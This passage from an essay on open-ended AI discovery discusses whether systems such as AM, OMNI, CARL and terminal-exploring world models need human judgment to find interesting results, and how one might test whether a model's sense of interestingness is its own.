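The feedback, however, came from people. A concept counted only if it was on the list, so a brilliant idea that no textbook contains would have earned nothing. The program learned to rediscover mathematics that people already valued. It also didn't get very far, since the 24 items it found were only about 13% of the list. Starting from zero and counting, it developed addition, multiplication and divisibility, and from basic arithmetic it reached powers and prime numbers. By the time it found the primes, its theory was so large that it could do little with them.

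Testing a new method against a known list is reasonable, since nobody can score discoveries that haven't been made yet. The next test would be to evolve a measure on number theory, use it in a field with no textbook, and ask mathematicians which results they would want to pursue. If they preferred its results to the results from HR's measures, the program would have learned something more general than the contents of one book.

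### Models that choose their own experience

A more recent experiment did not use the list. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) describes a model that explores a computer terminal, the text window in which people type commands. The company Induction Labs wanted to train a world model, which predicts how the terminal will respond. The company's method produced up to five times more diverse states, and this stage of training used no human-supervised data. The resulting model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a terminal benchmark it had not been trained on.

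This success with self-chosen experience weakens the idea that a person has to pick out what is worth learning. But the claim about human data covers only one stage, so earlier stages may have used plenty of it. Also, every command in a terminal exists because a programmer wanted it, so an explorer that tries something new there will often come across something useful. AM had a similar advantage in Lisp. The same method might do much worse in an environment that people hadn't already filled with useful things.

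*ECHO*, a 2026 paper, provides similar evidence by training a terminal agent to predict the text that comes back after each command, alongside the usual reward for completing a task. On a standard set of terminal tasks, this raised a small model's success rate from 2.70% to 5.17% and a larger model's from 5.17% to 10.79%. Agents could sometimes improve through exploration alone, with no reward for success. But prediction affects what the agent learns from its experience more than which experience it looks for, so it is only a partial substitute for a selection criterion.

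In *The Artificial Experimentalist*, Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called CARL in Lenia, a less familiar world where simulated patterns grow and move according to a fixed rule. At the start of each episode, CARL draws its own goal and tries to reach it by adding or removing a little activity at each step. It found stable moving patterns more often than hand-made search methods did, and it learned to steer them.

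No one had to specify CARL's goal for each episode. But Cvjetko and colleagues built the generator that produces its goals, and stable moving patterns are what researchers already look for in Lenia.

The second claim, that only human judgment can make the search efficient enough to be practical, remains unproven, and these results make it less likely. The systems make discoveries efficiently with little or no human judgment during the search. However, they all work within settings that people prepared, and none has run long enough to show that it would keep making discoveries.

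### Whether a person's interests suit a machine

Human judgment could point the learner in the wrong direction even if it makes the search more efficient. Herrmann and Schmidhuber object to OMNI on these grounds, because people and current AI systems learn in very different ways and start with different knowledge. A language model also has no special access to the limits of its own understanding, so it judges what it could usefully learn next much as it would for any other learner.

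They worry most about subjects that people haven't explored, because human writing offers little guidance there on which directions are promising. An open-ended system would presumably reach such subjects eventually.

For these reasons, they hold that a truly open-ended system must run by itself, without people filtering its output, designing its curriculum or supplying it with artificial data. This is too strict as a general condition, because human culture is one of the two standard examples of open-endedness and depends on human judgment at every step. The condition makes more sense as a description of what a machine would need to continue without us.

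Zhang and colleagues have a good answer to part of the objection, because OMNI uses the learner's own progress as well as human taste. A note in the prompt was also enough to correct the model's mistake about synonyms. Zhang and colleagues doubt that any formula could replace the model without running into Goodhart's law.

The two sides could agree to use the learner's own record to judge what it can learn next, but they disagree about whether human taste is a good guide to what is worth learning. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the same learner in a simulated world with unfamiliar laws of physics. A language model would choose the tasks for one copy, and the other would choose its own based on its learning progress. Researchers would then compare the copies on tasks neither had practised.

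Human and machine curiosity may also overlap more than the objection assumes. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, compared adults, children aged 8 to 12 and AI agents in Crafter. They calculated three quantities for each player:

- **Entropy:** how varied the situations the player visits are.
- **Information gain:** how novel, on average, the changes the player sees are.
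- **Empowerment:** how much influence the player has over the world.

Entropy, information gain and empowerment were all higher for people who explored further in the game. In children, entropy and empowerment were more closely related to progress than information gain was. In both people and agents, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising.

None of these quantities refers to human taste, so a machine may be able to calculate for itself part of what guides human exploration. But the evidence is only a correlation. Someone who is good at the game will reach more places and gain more control over it, whatever their motives. People also designed Crafter for people, and players do well in it by exploring and gaining control. Herrmann and Schmidhuber allow that humans and machines might eventually come to share an idea of what is interesting, but they don't think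 one can assume that today's language models already have it.

### Making things that people value

The third claim is easier to defend. Whether people value an artifact depends on their needs and tastes as well as on the artifact. A process with no information about those needs and tastes can satisfy them only by chance, which is unlikely when most possible artifacts are worthless.

People value much of what evolution produced, which seems to make it a counterexample here too, but the reply that we are its products is much stronger in this case. Fruit tastes sweet to us because our ancestors ate it, and many plants benefited when animals spread their seeds. The mould that produces penicillin had to compete with bacteria, and some bacteria also make people ill. We share a planet and a chemistry with other living things, so their solutions often suit our problems. A process in a simulated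 world would have no such connection to us unless someone built it in.

People can also come to value something after it appears. Go players learned from AlphaGo's moves, which they would rarely have played themselves, because they already cared about winning and the moves won games. It is harder to imagine people coming to value a million arrangements of silverware, which serve no goal they already have.

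Even if all this is right, the human standard doesn't have to guide the search. A program could explore by its own criterion, and people could then choose what they wanted from the results, as farmers chose which wild grasses to plant. This works only if there isn't too much to look through. If one artifact in a million is worth having and a person can examine 1,000 a day, finding one would take almost three years on average. A mechanical filter that removed 99.9% of the worthless ones without losing any good ones would cut that to about one day.

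The third claim is therefore true in a weak form. Somebody's sense of value has to enter at some point, whether in the choice of environment, during the search or at the end. But the system doesn't necessarily have to consult people, or a model of people, each time it decides what to explore next.

### What it means to borrow a standard

A language model learned its sense of what is interesting from human writing. Some people conclude that the model only borrows our standard and has none of its own. They assume that a standard is borrowed if it came from someone else.

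If a standard is borrowed whenever it was learned from other people, then nearly everyone's standards are borrowed. A music student learns from teachers and recordings which pieces are worth hearing, and a young mathematician picks up a supervisor's sense of which problems are deep. Nobody concludes that the mathematician has no taste, so we can't tell whether a standard is someone's own just from where it came from.

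There are real differences between the two cases. A child explores before anyone explains what is interesting, and a mathematician's taste changes after months on a problem that turns out to be empty. A language model that labels tasks in OMNI does so without ever having practised them, and its labels don't change when a task disappoints. These differences have to do with how the standard is used and corrected, and one can test for them. Three abilities seem to matter most:

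One test of an AI judge is whether it can assess work that no human has judged, which it can't do if it only repeats human opinions. Gangloff's judge passed an easy version of this test, on papers newer than itself, but it did badly on definitions.

*Discovery Foundation Models* points out that a search can't find a property its evaluator ignores, however long it runs. It proposes letting evidence overturn the evaluator too. Suppose a program rates definitions by the length of the proofs that use them. If it finds that the definitions it rated lowest have shortened hundreds of later proofs, it should change how it rates definitions.

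A program's standard of what is interesting can drift at random, so the program needs something to check each new version against, such as how many theorems it can now prove. That deeper aim may also have come from people, but a mathematician who revises a taste for long proofs is in much the same position.

Current systems revise what they try more readily than the standards they use to judge it. *Discovery Foundation Models* describes GALILEO, a drug-discovery system in which laboratory measurements changed the biological targets, tests and molecules it tried next, but the overall aim of finding treatments stayed the same. EURISKO came closer to revising its standards in one respect, because it revised the heuristics that guided it, though within a language built for that purpose.

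A system that always agrees with people about what is interesting might have its own standard, or it might have copied ours. Cases where it disagrees with people and turns out to be right are more informative. But a system that disagreed at random would also be right sometimes, so researchers would have to record its judgments in advance and count the failures.

For example, suppose mathematicians reject a large set of new definitions as uninteresting and, judging from experience, 5% of such rejects eventually prove useful. A model picks out 20 of them as promising. By luck alone, about one of the 20 should prove useful. If six did, the probability of a result that good by chance would be about 1 in 3,000, and it would be reasonable to conclude that the model had detected something the mathematicians had missed.

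Someone would still have to decide what "useful" means. If it means that mathematicians later change their minds, human judgment still decides, although it is better informed than it was at first. If it means that the definitions shorten proofs, a program can check that without asking anyone. AlphaGo's moves went against the judgment of professional players and could be shown to be right without asking them, because the rules of Go determine who has won. But those games only tested how to win, and whether Go is worth playing was not in dispute.

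EvoAbstract could not have passed this third test because its reward gave no credit for anything outside the textbook. OMNI's language model could in principle pass it if someone kept a record of the tasks it approved against human advice and what those tasks led to.

A system that passed all three tests would own its standard in roughly the way a person does, but it might also be less useful to people. The more freely a system can revise what it finds interesting, the further its interests can move from ours, and a standard that suits its own learning could lead it to subjects that nobody wants to read about. A developer who wants results that people value therefore has a reason to keep taking part of the standard from people.
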